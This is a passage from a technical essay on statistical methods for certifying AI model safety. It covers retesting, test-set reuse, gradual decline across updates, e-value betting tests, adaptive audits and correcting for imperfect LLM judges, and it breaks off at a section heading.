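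Averaging p-values across rounds can cause an error even when the search finds a bad setting. If one round gives a p-value of 1 and 29 others give values near zero, the average is 0.033, which is below 5%. The algorithm would normally return to the bad setting and raise the average, but reporting the largest p-value is simpler and safer. Feng and colleagues checked the search against a full grid of 100 settings for one attack on one ResNet. After enough rounds, the search's estimate was higher than the true maximum on the grid. If both methods used the same settings, better searching cannot explain the higher estimate, because an average of p-values cannot exceed the largest one. Randomness in the attack or the search is a more likely cause, and it could make the estimate too low for another model.

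Another weakness of PROSAC is that it chooses one setting for all images, while a real attacker can try several on each. Suppose ten settings each fool the model on a different 5% of images. The highest risk for any one setting is 5%, so the model counts as safe at α = 10%, but an attacker who tries all ten succeeds on half the images. To account for this attacker, the evaluator can count an image as a failure if any setting fools the model on it. This gives a single pass/fail test of the whole attack with one p-value, but it requires running every setting on every image.

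PROSAC's certificate covers one attack at one budget. Feng and colleagues don't let the attacker choose the budget, because no model could keep its risk low against unlimited changes. An evaluator can extend the certificate to several known attacks by taking the largest of their p-values, again without a correction. The extended certificate still doesn't cover attacks invented later or larger budgets. The definition of adversarial risk also ignores images the model misclassifies without an attack, so a classifier that is always wrong would have zero risk. An evaluator therefore needs a separate limit on ordinary errors.

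### Trying again after a failure

A developer whose model fails the test can draw fresh cases and try again. If the model is exactly at the threshold and each test has an error level of 5%, the chance that it passes at least once in 14 attempts is

$$1-0.95^{14} = 51\%.$$

Each test is valid by itself, but the chance of false certification grows with repeated attempts because the developer needs only one pass. Looking repeatedly at one growing sample causes a similar problem. Retesting mainly helps models near the threshold. A model that fails 3% of the time has only about a 0.16% chance of passing the 299-trial test at least once in 14 attempts.

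If the authority allows 14 attempts in total, it can apply the Bonferroni correction and require 561 clean trials in each. If it sets no limit, it can halve the significance level with each attempt, using 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on. These levels never add up to more than 5%. The first attempt then requires 368 clean trials, each later attempt requires about 69 more than the one before, and the fourteenth requires 1,264. An honest developer who passes at the first attempt needs only 69 more trials than a single test at 5% would require.

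Neither rule works if the developer can hide failed attempts. Rubin uses the example of a researcher who tests 20 hypotheses at the 5% level, finds that only the thirteenth is significant, and reports only that one. According to Deborah Mayo, the philosopher who developed the idea of severity, the reported 5% is misleading because the researcher actually searched through 20 tests, a procedure with an error rate of up to 64%. Rubin disagrees, arguing that the 64% applies to the claim that at least one of the 20 null hypotheses is false, which the researcher never made, and that the error rate for the thirteenth hypothesis is still 5%. But Rubin accepts that hiding the other results can bias wider conclusions.

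Rubin's argument has some merit when the claims are separate. If a model has separate certificates for 20 kinds of harm, a customer who decided beforehand that only one kind matters to them faces a 5% error rate on that one. The argument does not apply to secret retests of the same model. The cap is meant to limit how often an unsafe model obtains a certificate, and 14 hidden attempts raise that probability to 51% whichever result the developer reports. Mayo's advice to check results against a plan registered in advance suits certification well. An authority could refuse to consider any test that the developer did not register before running it.

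### Using the same test set again

New test cases are expensive, so developers often test each new version of a model on the same ones. This can make false certification far more likely than retesting on new cases would. Suppose a model fails 3% of the time and gives harmful answers to 9 of 299 prompts. If the developer sees those nine prompts and makes the model refuse them, the new version passes although its true failure rate has hardly changed. The test's p-value of 0.05 is no longer valid, because the developer used the test prompts to change the model.

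The damage depends on how much the developer learns from each test. Suppose the evaluator keeps the prompts secret, reports only "pass" or "fail", and stops at the first pass. Each new version can then depend only on the fact that all the earlier ones failed. The developer could have written down the whole series before the first test, so the Bonferroni correction works as it does for a list of settings. One secret set of 561 prompts can serve for all 14 attempts, provided that a version passes only if it has no failures.

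If the evaluator also reports the number of failures, the developer can respond differently to each count, so an enormous number of versions might reach a later test. A Bonferroni correction over all of them would require about 12,500 clean prompts for the same 14 attempts. In 2015, Dwork and colleagues proposed a more efficient method called the *reusable holdout*. It compares a model's result on the secret test set with its result on the training data. If the two are close, the developer sees only the training result. Otherwise, the developer sees the secret result with random noise added. The noise makes it hard to tailor a model to particular test cases, but it also makes each answer less precise, which is a serious problem when the evaluator wants to measure a failure rate below 1%.

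Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) point out in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* that such methods also cannot evaluate an update that uses new kinds of input, because the old test set does not include those inputs. The evaluator then has to collect new cases. For example, a stored set of text prompts cannot test a version that also reads a user's files.

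### Gradual decline across updates

Feng, Emerson and Simon studied a danger that remains even if every test gives the right answer. Suppose version 1 of a model fails 0.2% of the time, and a regulator approves an update if its failure rate is at most 0.1 percentage points higher than the previous version's. After ten updates, the failure rate can reach 1.2%, although each update met the rule. Drug researchers call this *bio-creep*. It happens because the standard of comparison declines along with the model, so a stricter error level doesn't prevent it.

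The simulations involved software that diagnoses a disease, and measured its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update was acceptable if it was at most 5 percentage points worse on either measure and better on at least one. The simulated manufacturer proposed updates that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. Each update was acceptable compared with the previous version, but two in a row left the software worse on both measures.

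| Rule for approving an update | Final specificity | Final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.7% | 78.8% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.9% | 71.5% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| Compare with all approved versions, with a limit on total errors | 78.1% | 77.8% |

Comparing updates only with the first version worked well here but badly in another simulation, where the updates improved at first and then alternately declined and improved. The first version soon became such a weak standard that the rule approved large declines. Final specificity was 74.9%, compared with 79.9% under the rule in the last row.

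That rule combines several methods from this section. A new version has to be acceptable compared with every approved version, so these comparisons need no correction for multiple testing. The evaluator runs them in order from the oldest version to the newest and stops at the first failure. Because the manufacturer keeps proposing updates, the rule also limits the expected number of bad approvals. In the simulations, the limit was 0.2 within any window of 15 time points.

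This rule also slows the approval of good updates. When every proposed update was 4 points better on both measures, average specificity over the whole period was 75.3% under this rule, 77.0% when updates were compared only with the last approved version, and 79.0% when every update was approved. A second rule restores some of the manufacturer's error budget after a proven improvement, but it raised the average only to 75.7%. Feng, Emerson and Simon also found that no such rule can control errors indefinitely without losing much of the benefit of updates. If the limit covers an unending period, the error budget eventually runs out, and if it covers a window, errors accumulate from one window to the next. They suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary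 settings* (2020), adds that these guarantees require the data to come from the same distribution throughout.

A fixed risk threshold gives AI evaluators a simple defense against bio-creep. If every version has to pass its own test against α = 1%, a series of small declines cannot lower the standard, although a model that starts at 0.2% can still drift up to nearly 1%. The chance of at least one false certification still grows with the number of versions tested. If a developer releases a new version every week, each exactly at the threshold, and each test has a 5% chance of falsely certifying it, that chance reaches 93% over a year. Keeping it below 5% takes 692 clean trials per version instead of 299, or about 36,000 fresh cases a year instead of 15,500.

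## Testing while the data arrive

A developer can also get extra chances to pass with a single sample, by checking the p-value as results come in and stopping as soon as it falls to δ. With α = 1% and δ = 5%, the developer would certify the model after 299 trials with no failures, 473 with one, or 628 with two. Each rule alone has at most a 5% probability of false certification, but a model exactly at the threshold has a 7.6% chance of passing at one of the first two points and 9.3% at one of the first three.

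The error keeps growing with more checks. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gave the standard figures for a trial of two equally good treatments, tested at the 5% level after each equal batch of patients:

| Number of checks | Chance of at least one significant result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

If researchers keep testing without limit as data arrive, the chance of a false positive approaches 100%. It grows more slowly than with separate tests, where ten at the 5% level would give a 40% chance, because each check reuses the earlier data. Pocock surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that the investigators in 33 of them analyzed results before the end, most without a rule for when to stop.

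### Betting against "unsafe"

An *e-value* is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. An *e-process* is a running series of such values, E₁, E₂ and so on, whose expected value is still at most 1 at whatever trial the evaluator stops, even if the results so far influence that choice. *Ville's inequality* then says that, for every unsafe model,

$$\Pr\big(E_t \ge 1/\delta \ \text{ for some } t\big) \le \delta.$$

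The evaluator can therefore check after every trial and certify the model the first time E reaches 1/δ. To see why, suppose the evaluator stops then, or at trial n if E has not yet reached 1/δ. The expected value of E at the stop is at most 1. If a share x of all runs stop with E at 1/δ or more, the expected value is at least x/δ, so x is at most δ. This bound holds for every n, so it also holds without a limit on the number of trials. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), a textbook by Ramdas and Wang, describes the result as a version of Markov's inequality that covers all times at once.

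E can be read as a gambler's wealth. The evaluator starts with 1 unit of play money and bets on each trial that the model will pass. With α = 1%, a stake of 99 units wins 1 unit if the model passes and is lost if it fails. These odds are fair for a model exactly at the threshold and unfavorable for a worse one, so no betting strategy can expect to make money on an unsafe model. If the evaluator nevertheless turns 1 unit into 20, the model is either safe or very lucky. (This is the scale on which Chugg and colleagues pay their staged rewards.)

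A natural way to choose the stake is the *likelihood ratio*. The evaluator assumes a failure rate for a good model, say 0.2%, and after each trial multiplies the wealth by the probability of the result at 0.2% divided by its probability at 1%:

$$\text{pass: } \frac{0.998}{0.99} \approx 1.0081, \qquad\qquad \text{failure: } \frac{0.002}{0.01} = 0.2.$$

This amounts to betting 80% of the current wealth on every trial. For a model at the threshold, the expected multiplier is 0.99 × (0.998/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1, as required, and for a worse model it is lower. Wealth reaches 20 after 373 trials without a failure. Each failure divides wealth by five, and recovering the loss takes about 200 more passes. The evaluator therefore certifies the model at trial 373 if it has not failed, at trial 574 if it has failed once, at trial 775 if it has failed twice, and so on. A model with a true failure rate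 of 0.2% is certified after about 620 trials on average.

The boldest strategy bets all the evaluator's wealth on every trial. Each pass multiplies that wealth by 1/0.99, and 299 clean trials are enough to certify the model, so the strategy is equivalent to the 299-trial rule. A single failure permanently reduces the wealth to zero. The 80% bet needs 74 more clean trials but can recover from failures. A model with a 0.2% failure rate passes the all-in test 55% of the time, while the 80% bet eventually certifies it with probability 1.

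The assumed rate affects power but not validity. With the 80% bet, wealth tends to shrink in the long run if the model fails more than about 0.5% of the time, even though a model that fails 0.6% of the time is safe. An evaluator who is unsure can split the starting money, betting half as if a good model failed 0.2% of the time and half as if it failed 0.5%. The total is still an e-process and is never less than half of what the better strategy would have had alone. A run with no failures then takes 429 trials instead of 373. The evaluator may also change the stake from trial to trial, as long as each stake depends only on earlier results.

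For losses between 0 and 1, the multiplier for a loss L is 1 + λ(α − L), where the evaluator picks λ between 0 and 1/(1 − α). The 80% bet corresponds to λ = 0.81.

### How far trials may depend on each other

The proof needs the odds to be fair or unfavorable at every trial, given everything that has happened before. The null hypothesis is therefore

$$H_0:\quad \mathbb{E}\big[L_t \mid L_1,\dots,L_{t-1}\big] \ge \alpha \quad \text{for every trial } t.$$

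The test is valid as long as an unsafe model's chance of failing the next trial never drops below α. Every unsafe model meets this condition if the model is fixed and the cases are independent draws from the stated distribution. The trials don't have to be independent, though. As long as the condition holds, some trials may be harder than others, and the evaluator may choose the next case after seeing the last answer.

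An average failure rate above α does not ensure that a system will rarely be certified. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives an extreme example with a required success rate of more than 50%. One coin toss decides whether a system succeeds at every task or fails at every task. Its average success rate is 50%, so it should not pass. But if it succeeds at every task, each success multiplies wealth by 1.5, and wealth passes 20 after eight tasks. The system therefore gets a certificate half the time, when the limit was meant to be 5%.

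The same thing can happen in a safety test. Suppose a hidden setting, fixed when a session starts, makes a model fail throughout 1% of sessions and never in the others. An evaluator who runs all the trials in one session certifies the model 99% of the time. Paraphrases cause a milder version of this problem. If a model fails on all ten paraphrases of 1% of templates and passes all the others, then once it passes a template's first paraphrase, the bets on the other nine are sure to win, and the 80% bet certifies the model at least 68% of the time. The remedy, as with an ordinary p-value, is to treat each session or template as one trial.

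Bhardwaj and colleagues study systems made of several AI agents, where multiplying the agents' separate reliabilities can give a badly wrong estimate of the system's reliability. In their main experiment, two copies of one model failed together on 90% of the tasks on which either failed. An e-process avoids this problem because it scores the whole system once per task. They checked their software on 8,000 simulated systems exactly at the threshold, each with 500 tasks. For each of the six stakes they tried, at most 4.71% of the systems ever received a certificate.

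They also conclude that a badly chosen stake makes certification 28 times slower, taking an average of 403.9 tasks instead of 14.6. Those averages come from the same simulation, so they show how soon the false certificates appeared, not how long a reliable system has to wait. The stake that averaged 14.6 tasks would be a poor choice for a system that succeeds 90% of the time when the threshold is 80%, because nine successes and one failure would reduce the test's wealth to about 7% of what it was.

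### Audits that hunt for weaknesses

Auditors often choose each test case based on earlier answers. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) analyzes such audits with two bets. It defines a *failure mode* as a group of cases that makes up at least a set share of use (5% in the paper's experiments) and on which the model's accuracy is below a target. The first bet is against the claim that the model has no failure mode, so a type-I error is a false alarm. The second is against the claim that the auditor will have found a failure mode by trial m and will keep testing failing groups from then on. The model passes if the auditor wins the second bet.

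Zhou and colleagues prove that a valid procedure has at most a δ chance of passing a model before trial m, however good the model is. An auditor who has found nothing in the first m − 1 trials may still find a failure mode at trial m, and the earlier data would look the same either way.

The first test of the method used 448 science questions with simulated answers. In some versions the simulated model was weak in chemistry. An adaptive auditor used a neural network to predict from a question's text whether the model would get it wrong, and used the predictions to choose the next question. With a target of 85% accuracy, m = 40 and at most 250 questions, it found the weakness far more often than auditors that followed a fixed plan. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could finish in 15 to 25 questions. None of the methods reported a weakness in a model that had none.

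The second experiment used real outputs from a system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and 11 were below the 83% target. The auditor was not given these figures, but it learned to test the weak categories most.

In the first experiment, auditors with fixed plans often passed models that had a failure mode. Zhou and colleagues point out that these passes are not statistical errors, since the models did pass those particular audits, but that people may take them as proof of robustness. Passing doesn't even show that the auditor found no failure mode. It rejects only the claim that *every* group the auditor chose from trial m on was below the target. With a target of 85%, an auditor who alternates between a group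 at 80% and a group at 100% can eventually pass the model. Zhou and colleagues prove that passing implies robustness only as m goes to infinity, and only for an auditor whose choices are sure to settle on failing groups if any exist. To limit the probability of false certification over a stated distribution, an evaluator still has to draw cases from that distribution.

### When an AI system should release its answer

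Many coding systems write a program, test it, revise it and repeat. If the system stops at the first high score, a wrong program gets many chances to look right. Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, use the null hypothesis that the system cannot solve the task at all. Their rule has three steps:

1. Before deployment, collect the scores of wrong programs that nevertheless scored well.
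2. Turn each new program's score into a p-value, roughly the share of those collected scores that are at least as high.
3. Convert each p-value into a bet, multiply the results together, and release the program when wealth reaches 1/δ.

The rule was tested on short Python tasks with a small open-weight model, which wrote ten programs in a row for each task. The system received the results of 30 tests, and 70 others, hidden from it, determined whether a program was correct. The model wrote at least one correct program for 148 of the 178 tasks and none for the other 30.

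| Stopping rule | Wrong releases on the 30 unsolved tasks | Releases on the 148 solved tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated bets, δ = 10% | 0 | 77% |
| First p-value at or below 10% | 0 | 0% |
| First p-value at or below 20% | 2 | 99% |
| Model seems confident | 23 | 78% |
| Score is high and stable | 7 | 93% |

Of the 170 wrong programs collected, 24 had perfect scores, so even a perfect score gave a p-value of 0.146, and no single p-value could fall to 10%. Evidence from the bets could still accumulate over several programs. No wrong releases in 30 tasks gives a 95% upper bound of 9.5% on the wrong-release rate, just enough to support the 10% cap.

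One run that Cho and Sun describe shows how the rule can go wrong. The model kept producing a wrong program that passed 29 of the 30 visible tests. The rule counted each repetition as new evidence and multiplied wealth by 1.185, so wealth reached 5.5 after ten programs. The rule released nothing because it required wealth of 10, but at this pace it would have released the wrong program at the fourteenth attempt. With δ = 20%, the rule requires only 5, which this run would pass at the tenth program. Cho and Sun report one wrong release at that setting, at step ten.

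The guarantee assumes that, on an unsolvable task, the next score is never more likely to be high than a random draw from the collected scores, whatever came before. A system that repeats itself violates this assumption in the same way as the coin-toss example. Cho and Sun prove that even a small violation at each step can make the error grow exponentially with the number of steps. *Asymptotic e-processes* (Massiani, Schulze and Mollenhauer, 2026) studies the same compounding in bets that rely on estimated quantities. If the expected multiplier for each trial is 1.001 instead of 1, the 5% cap rises to 13.6% over 1,000 trials. An evaluator who relies on estimates therefore needs to limit the number of trials.

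The condition is easier to guarantee if the evaluator controls the order of the cases. In *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do this for programs that improve themselves by proposing edited versions and keeping one that does better on a fixed list of tasks. They run the tasks in random order, so each remaining task is equally likely to come next, and stop once they can accept a version or rule them all out. In six recorded series in which the model Qwen 3.5-9B rewrote its own instructions, this method used an average of 19.4% of the possible test runs and produced no wrong verdicts. The guarantee covers only the tasks on the list.

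### What early stopping costs

Allowing early stopping can greatly reduce a test's power. In an example with 100 normally distributed observations from Koning and van Meer's *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025), a conventional test detects the effect 91% of the time. A likelihood-ratio bet detects it 79% of the time if the evaluator guesses the size of the effect exactly, and 47% if the evaluator has to learn it from the data. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) reports that existing methods often need nearly twice the sample to match a conventional test.

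The comparison is less one-sided if it counts the trials that early stopping saves. For α = 1% and a model that fails 0.2% of the time:

| Rule | Average number of trials | Chance of a certificate at R = 1% | at R = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 773 trials, at most 3 failures | 773 | 5.0% | 93% |
| 1,000 trials, at most 4 failures | 1,000 | 2.9% | 95% |
| 80% bet, up to 1,000 trials | about 570 | 4.5% | 90% |

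The bet may need more trials than the 773-trial test but uses fewer on average. *Anytime Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* (2022) found a similar pattern in simulations. The bet's error is below 5% because Ville's inequality covers an unlimited number of trials, and some of the false certificates it allows for would come after trial 1,000. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) analyzes the gap between the 5% bound and the actual error. An evaluator who fixes a maximum number of trials could use this gap to set the threshold slightly below 20.

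An evaluator who can schedule the checks in advance can use a *group-sequential test*, which needs less data. Pocock's version uses the same stricter level at every check, 1.58% for five checks and 1.06% for ten. These levels are less strict than the Bonferroni levels of 1% and 0.5% because they account for the overlap between checks. The O'Brien–Fleming version is very strict early on and close to the full level at the end. *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, the plan for an intensive care trial, uses this version with levels of 0.15%, 1.81% and 4.37% for three checks, and the two extra checks raise the sample only from 546 patients to 560. These standard levels rely on normal approximations, so for rare failures an evaluator should compute them from the binomial distribution.

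Koning and van Meer show that an evaluator can also make any fixed-size test safe to stop early without losing power at the planned end. After each trial, the evaluator calculates the probability that a model at the threshold would go on to pass, given the results so far. If a model has failed twice in the first 600 trials of the 1,000-trial test above, that probability is 23.7%. An evaluator who cannot finish the test can use 23.7% as the error level of a new test, such as one that requires 144 trials without a failure, and the overall error is still at most 2.9%. However, a model with a 0.2% failure rate passes the shorter test 75% of the time, compared with 95% if the original test continues.

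This method alone rarely certifies a model early, because the probability reaches 100% only when the remaining trials can no longer change the result. An older method called *stochastic curtailment* stops sooner by accepting a slightly larger error. If the evaluator certifies once the probability reaches a level γ, the error is at most the original error divided by γ. The 1,000-trial test has an error of 2.87%, so γ can be as low as 57.4% without exceeding the 5% cap. A model with no failures then passes after 572 trials, and the test still certifies a model with a 0.2% failure rate at least 95% of the time.

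The 80% bet certifies a clean model earlier, at trial 373, and doesn't need a maximum number of trials, so it is the better choice if nobody knows in advance how long testing will last. But the number of trials needed still grows steeply for models close to the threshold, as it does with fixed-size tests. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) proves that no sequential test can avoid this.

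## When the failure labels come from an imperfect judge

Every test so far assumes that the failure labels are correct. People would have to read thousands of answers to label them by hand, so evaluators often use another language model, an *LLM judge*, to flag the harmful ones. The judge makes mistakes, and if the evaluator treats its labels as the truth, the probability of falsely certifying an unsafe model can exceed the cap.

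If a judge misses half of all failures and never flags a good answer, a model that fails 1% of the time appears to fail 0.5% of the time. With α = 1%, the 299-trial rule certifies this model 22% of the time instead of 5%. Larger tests are worse, because they measure the wrong rate more precisely. The 2,000-trial test that allows twelve failures certifies the model 79% of the time.

High agreement with people, which evaluators often cite to defend a judge, doesn't show that the judge can detect failures. If 1% of answers are failures, a judge that never flags anything agrees with people 99% of the time. Arawjo simulated comparisons between systems and found that, for several agreement measures on 1-to-5 ratings, false positives were most common at an agreement of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers call "almost perfect". The false positive rate returned to the intended level only when agreement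 exceeded 0.99. For pass/fail verdicts, higher agreement reduced the excess false positives but did not eliminate them.

### Converting the threshold

In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng and colleagues describe a judge by two error rates. The *true-positive rate*, TPR, is the probability that it flags a failure, and the *false-positive rate*, FPR, is the probability that it flags a good answer. The judge therefore flags a share

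$$R_J = \text{TPR}\cdot R + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-R)$$

of all answers. If TPR is above FPR, this share rises with the true risk R, so R is at or above α exactly when R_J is at or above

$$\alpha' = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,\alpha.$$

For the judge that misses half of all failures, α′ is 0.5%, and a test against that threshold has the right error level. An evaluator who doesn't know the judge's error rates has to estimate them:

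1. People label a small random sample of the model's answers, and the judge labels the same answers.
2. The evaluator estimates TPR from the answers that people called failures and FPR from the rest, then calculates α′.
3. The judge alone labels a much larger sample.
4. The evaluator certifies the model if the judge flags a smaller share of that sample than a critical value c.

For δ = 5%, the critical value is

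$$c = \alpha' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n_J}+\alpha^2\,\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{n_1}+(1-\alpha)^2\,\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{n_0}},$$

with the estimates in place of the true rates. Here n_J is the number of answers that only the judge labels, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of failures and good answers in the human-labelled sample. The three terms under the root account for chance in the judge's sample, in the TPR estimate and in the FPR estimate.

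Suppose α = 25%, TPR = 0.9 and FPR = 0.05, with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. Then α′ is 26.25%. For a model that fails 15% of the time, c is typically about 21.9%. The judge flags about 17.8% of the model's answers, so the model passes about 94% of the time. A direct test using only the 100 human labels certifies it 76% of the time.

### When the judge helps

Feng and colleagues first ran simulations with these values of α, δ and the sample sizes. They then tested small toxicity classifiers on two collections of online comments, Jigsaw and Hate Speech, counting each wrong classification as a failure. A third experiment used SafeRLHF, which contains safety-labeled answers from the language model Alpaca-7B. In 1,000 repeated draws per setting, the rate of false certification stayed at about 5% or below. The judge-based test certified more safe models than the direct test when the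 judge was good. With TPR at 95%, raising FPR to 50% erased that advantage.

For large samples, they prove that the judge helps exactly when

$$(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2 > \frac{1}{R(1-R)}\left[\alpha^2\,\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{R}+(1-\alpha)^2\,\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{1-R}\right].$$

In the example above, the left side is 0.72 and the right side is 0.54. For the same judge, but with a threshold of 1% and a model that fails 0.5% of the time, the right side is about 9.8. A judge with TPR = 0.9 would need an FPR below about 0.2% to help with that model.

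An evaluator who knew TPR and FPR exactly would do much better than any of the practical methods in the experiments. Feng and colleagues call this difference the *oracle gap*. Assuming ranges for these rates in advance narrows the gap, but wrong ranges can raise the probability of false certification. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the ranges from the human labels. This method reduced the mean squared error of the estimated failure rate by up to roughly 9%, or 30% when cases were also grouped by the judge's confidence. It adds some bias to reduce variance, which suits estimation better than certification.

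### What the theorem guarantees

*Noisy but Valid* claims "finite-sample Type-I error control" in its abstract, but its theorem gives only an asymptotic guarantee. The theorem bounds the probability of false certification by δ plus an unspecified constant times the sum of 1/√n_J, 1/√n₁ and 1/√n₀, so the bound approaches δ only as n_J, n₁ and n₀ all grow.

The n₁ term is the most worrying one for safety tests. If a model fails 1% of the time, 100 human labels contain one failure on average, and 37% of the time they contain none, so the evaluator can't estimate TPR at all. Having only a few failures can be just as bad. Suppose α = 1%, the judge misses half of all failures and never flags a good answer, and the human-labelled sample contains two failures. The judge catches both with probability 25%. The estimated TPR is then 100%, and the formula assigns it no uncertainty because TPR(1 − TPR)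 is zero. The evaluator tests against 1% when the correct α′ is 0.5%. With 10,000 judge labels, a model exactly at the threshold then almost always passes. Its overall chance of being certified is about 25%, five times the cap.

The Wald interval has this same defect, which here affects the estimate of the judge's error rates. Four examples in the paper, which Feng and colleagues chose to show the two tests disagreeing, illustrate how unstable such estimates can be. Each example uses 25 human labels for the same classifier and judge, but the estimated FPRs are 0%, 8%, 16% and 53%. In the last, the judge-based test certifies the classifier even though it is wrong 41% of the time and the threshold is 30%.

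Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximations may be inaccurate when the calibration set is very small or failures are rare, and suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds as a remedy. Other corrections for LLM judges also rely on large samples. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, a 1978 formula for imperfect medical tests that solves the equation for R_J to find R. The paper's confidence interval is approximate, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the estimator's distribution only for large samples.

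### A threshold of 1%

With the same judge (TPR = 0.9, FPR = 0.05), 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, lowering α to 1% gives a converted threshold α′ of 5.85% and a critical value that is typically about 2.2%. The judge flags about 5% of the answers even from a model that never fails, which is above that value. Such a model passes only about 5% of the time, when the judge happens to make nearly twice its usual share of false alarms on the human-labelled answers and so raises the estimated α′.

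With 10,000 judge labels, the judge-based test needs roughly 2,200 human labels to give the perfect model a 50% chance of being certified. A direct test certifies it every time with 299 human labels. The judge-based test needs more because it has to distinguish a flag rate of 5% from one of 5.85%, and with 100 human labels the FPR estimate has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. If the evaluator knew both error rates exactly, the perfect model would pass about 98% of the time.

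Error rates like these are realistic for a recent model. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. It recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. The exact 95% interval for that rate is 0.7% to 9%, which is far too wide for a 1% threshold.

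An evaluator can remove the false alarms by having people check every answer the judge flags. The share of answers confirmed as failures is then TPR × R, which doesn't depend on FPR. Suppose the judge catches 90 of 100 known failures. With 97.5% confidence, its TPR is at least 82%. If the judge then screens 446 new answers and people confirm no failures among those it flags, the evaluator can certify the model at 1%, allowing a 2.5% chance of error at each step. People check only about 22 answers in this second step. Finding the 100 known failures is harder, because a random sample would need about 10,000 answers to contain that many if the model fails 1% of the time. The evaluator could use failures from older models or ones that testers provoked, but would then have to assume that the judge catches the new model's failures equally often.

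### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, uses the judge without modelling its error rates. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many machine predictions and few real measurements. Applied to failure rates, its estimate is

$$\hat R = \hat R_{\text{human}} + \lambda\,(\hat R_J - \hat R'_J).$$

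The first term is the failure rate among the human-labelled answers. The terms in brackets are the shares of answers the judge flags in the large sample and in the human-labelled one. If the judge flags 6% of the large sample but 7% of the human-labelled one, the human-labelled answers probably contain a higher share of failures than the large sample, so the formula lowers the estimate. The original method sets λ = 1. A later version, *PPI++* (2023), chooses λ from the data, because with λ = 1 a poor judge can make the interval wider than one computed from the human labels alone.

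In Feng and colleagues' experiments, PPI usually had more power than their judge-based test, especially when the judge was poor. One likely reason is that PPI uses the failure rate in the human labels directly, while the judge-based test uses those labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. Feng and colleagues defend their test as a diagnostic tool because it shows whether a judge misses failures or raises false alarms.

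The benefit of PPI depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. In Arawjo's formula, adding the judge's labels multiplies the effective number of human labels by about 1/(1 − ρ²) when the judge's sample is much larger. For a judge with TPR = 0.9 and FPR = 0.05, ρ² is 0.70 if the model fails 25% of the time and 0.13 if it fails 1% of the time. Combining 100 human labels with 10,000 judge labels is then equivalent to having about 330 human labels in the first case and about 115 in the second. Arawjo considers a judge with ρ² below 0.2 too poor to use.

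Most versions of PPI, including the standard p-values of Angelopoulos and colleagues, have only an asymptotic guarantee, which can be badly wrong when failures are rare. If people find no failures, the PPI++ test in *Noisy but Valid* sets both λ and the estimated standard error to zero, then certifies the model however few answers they labelled. With a failure threshold of α = 1% and 100 human labels, a model exactly at the threshold passes at least 37% of the time. Simulations with a threshold of 25% cannot reveal this problem, because a model at that threshold almost never gives 100 answers without a failure.

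Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a version that is valid at every sample size, provided that the losses have a known maximum. It splits the error level between a bound on the judge's flag rate and a bound on the correction, and computes both with the Waudby-Smith–Ramdas method. This version sets λ = 1, so when failures are rare it is subject to the noise from all the judge's false alarms. In the 1% example, the normal approximation with λ = 1 already needs about 1,500 human labels to give a perfect model a 50% chance of being certified, and the version valid at every sample size needs more.

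### Using the judge on another model

Human labels are expensive, so an evaluator may want to measure a judge's error rates once and use them for many models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that these rates can differ greatly between models. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the judge Mistral Large had a TPR − FPR of 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. On mathematics questions, the values were closer, at 0.40 and 0.52. In one of the two subjects, using one set of error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

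A certificate is at risk when the judge catches a smaller share of the new model's failures than of the old one's. If its TPR was 90% on the old model but is 50% on the new one, and it raises no false alarms, the evaluator tests against 0.9% when the correct cutoff is 0.5%. With 10,000 judge labels, a new model exactly at the 1% threshold almost always passes. A developer can unintentionally cause this drop by training the model against the judge, because the remaining failures are mostly ones the judge misses. Each new version therefore needs its own human labels.

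### When people disagree

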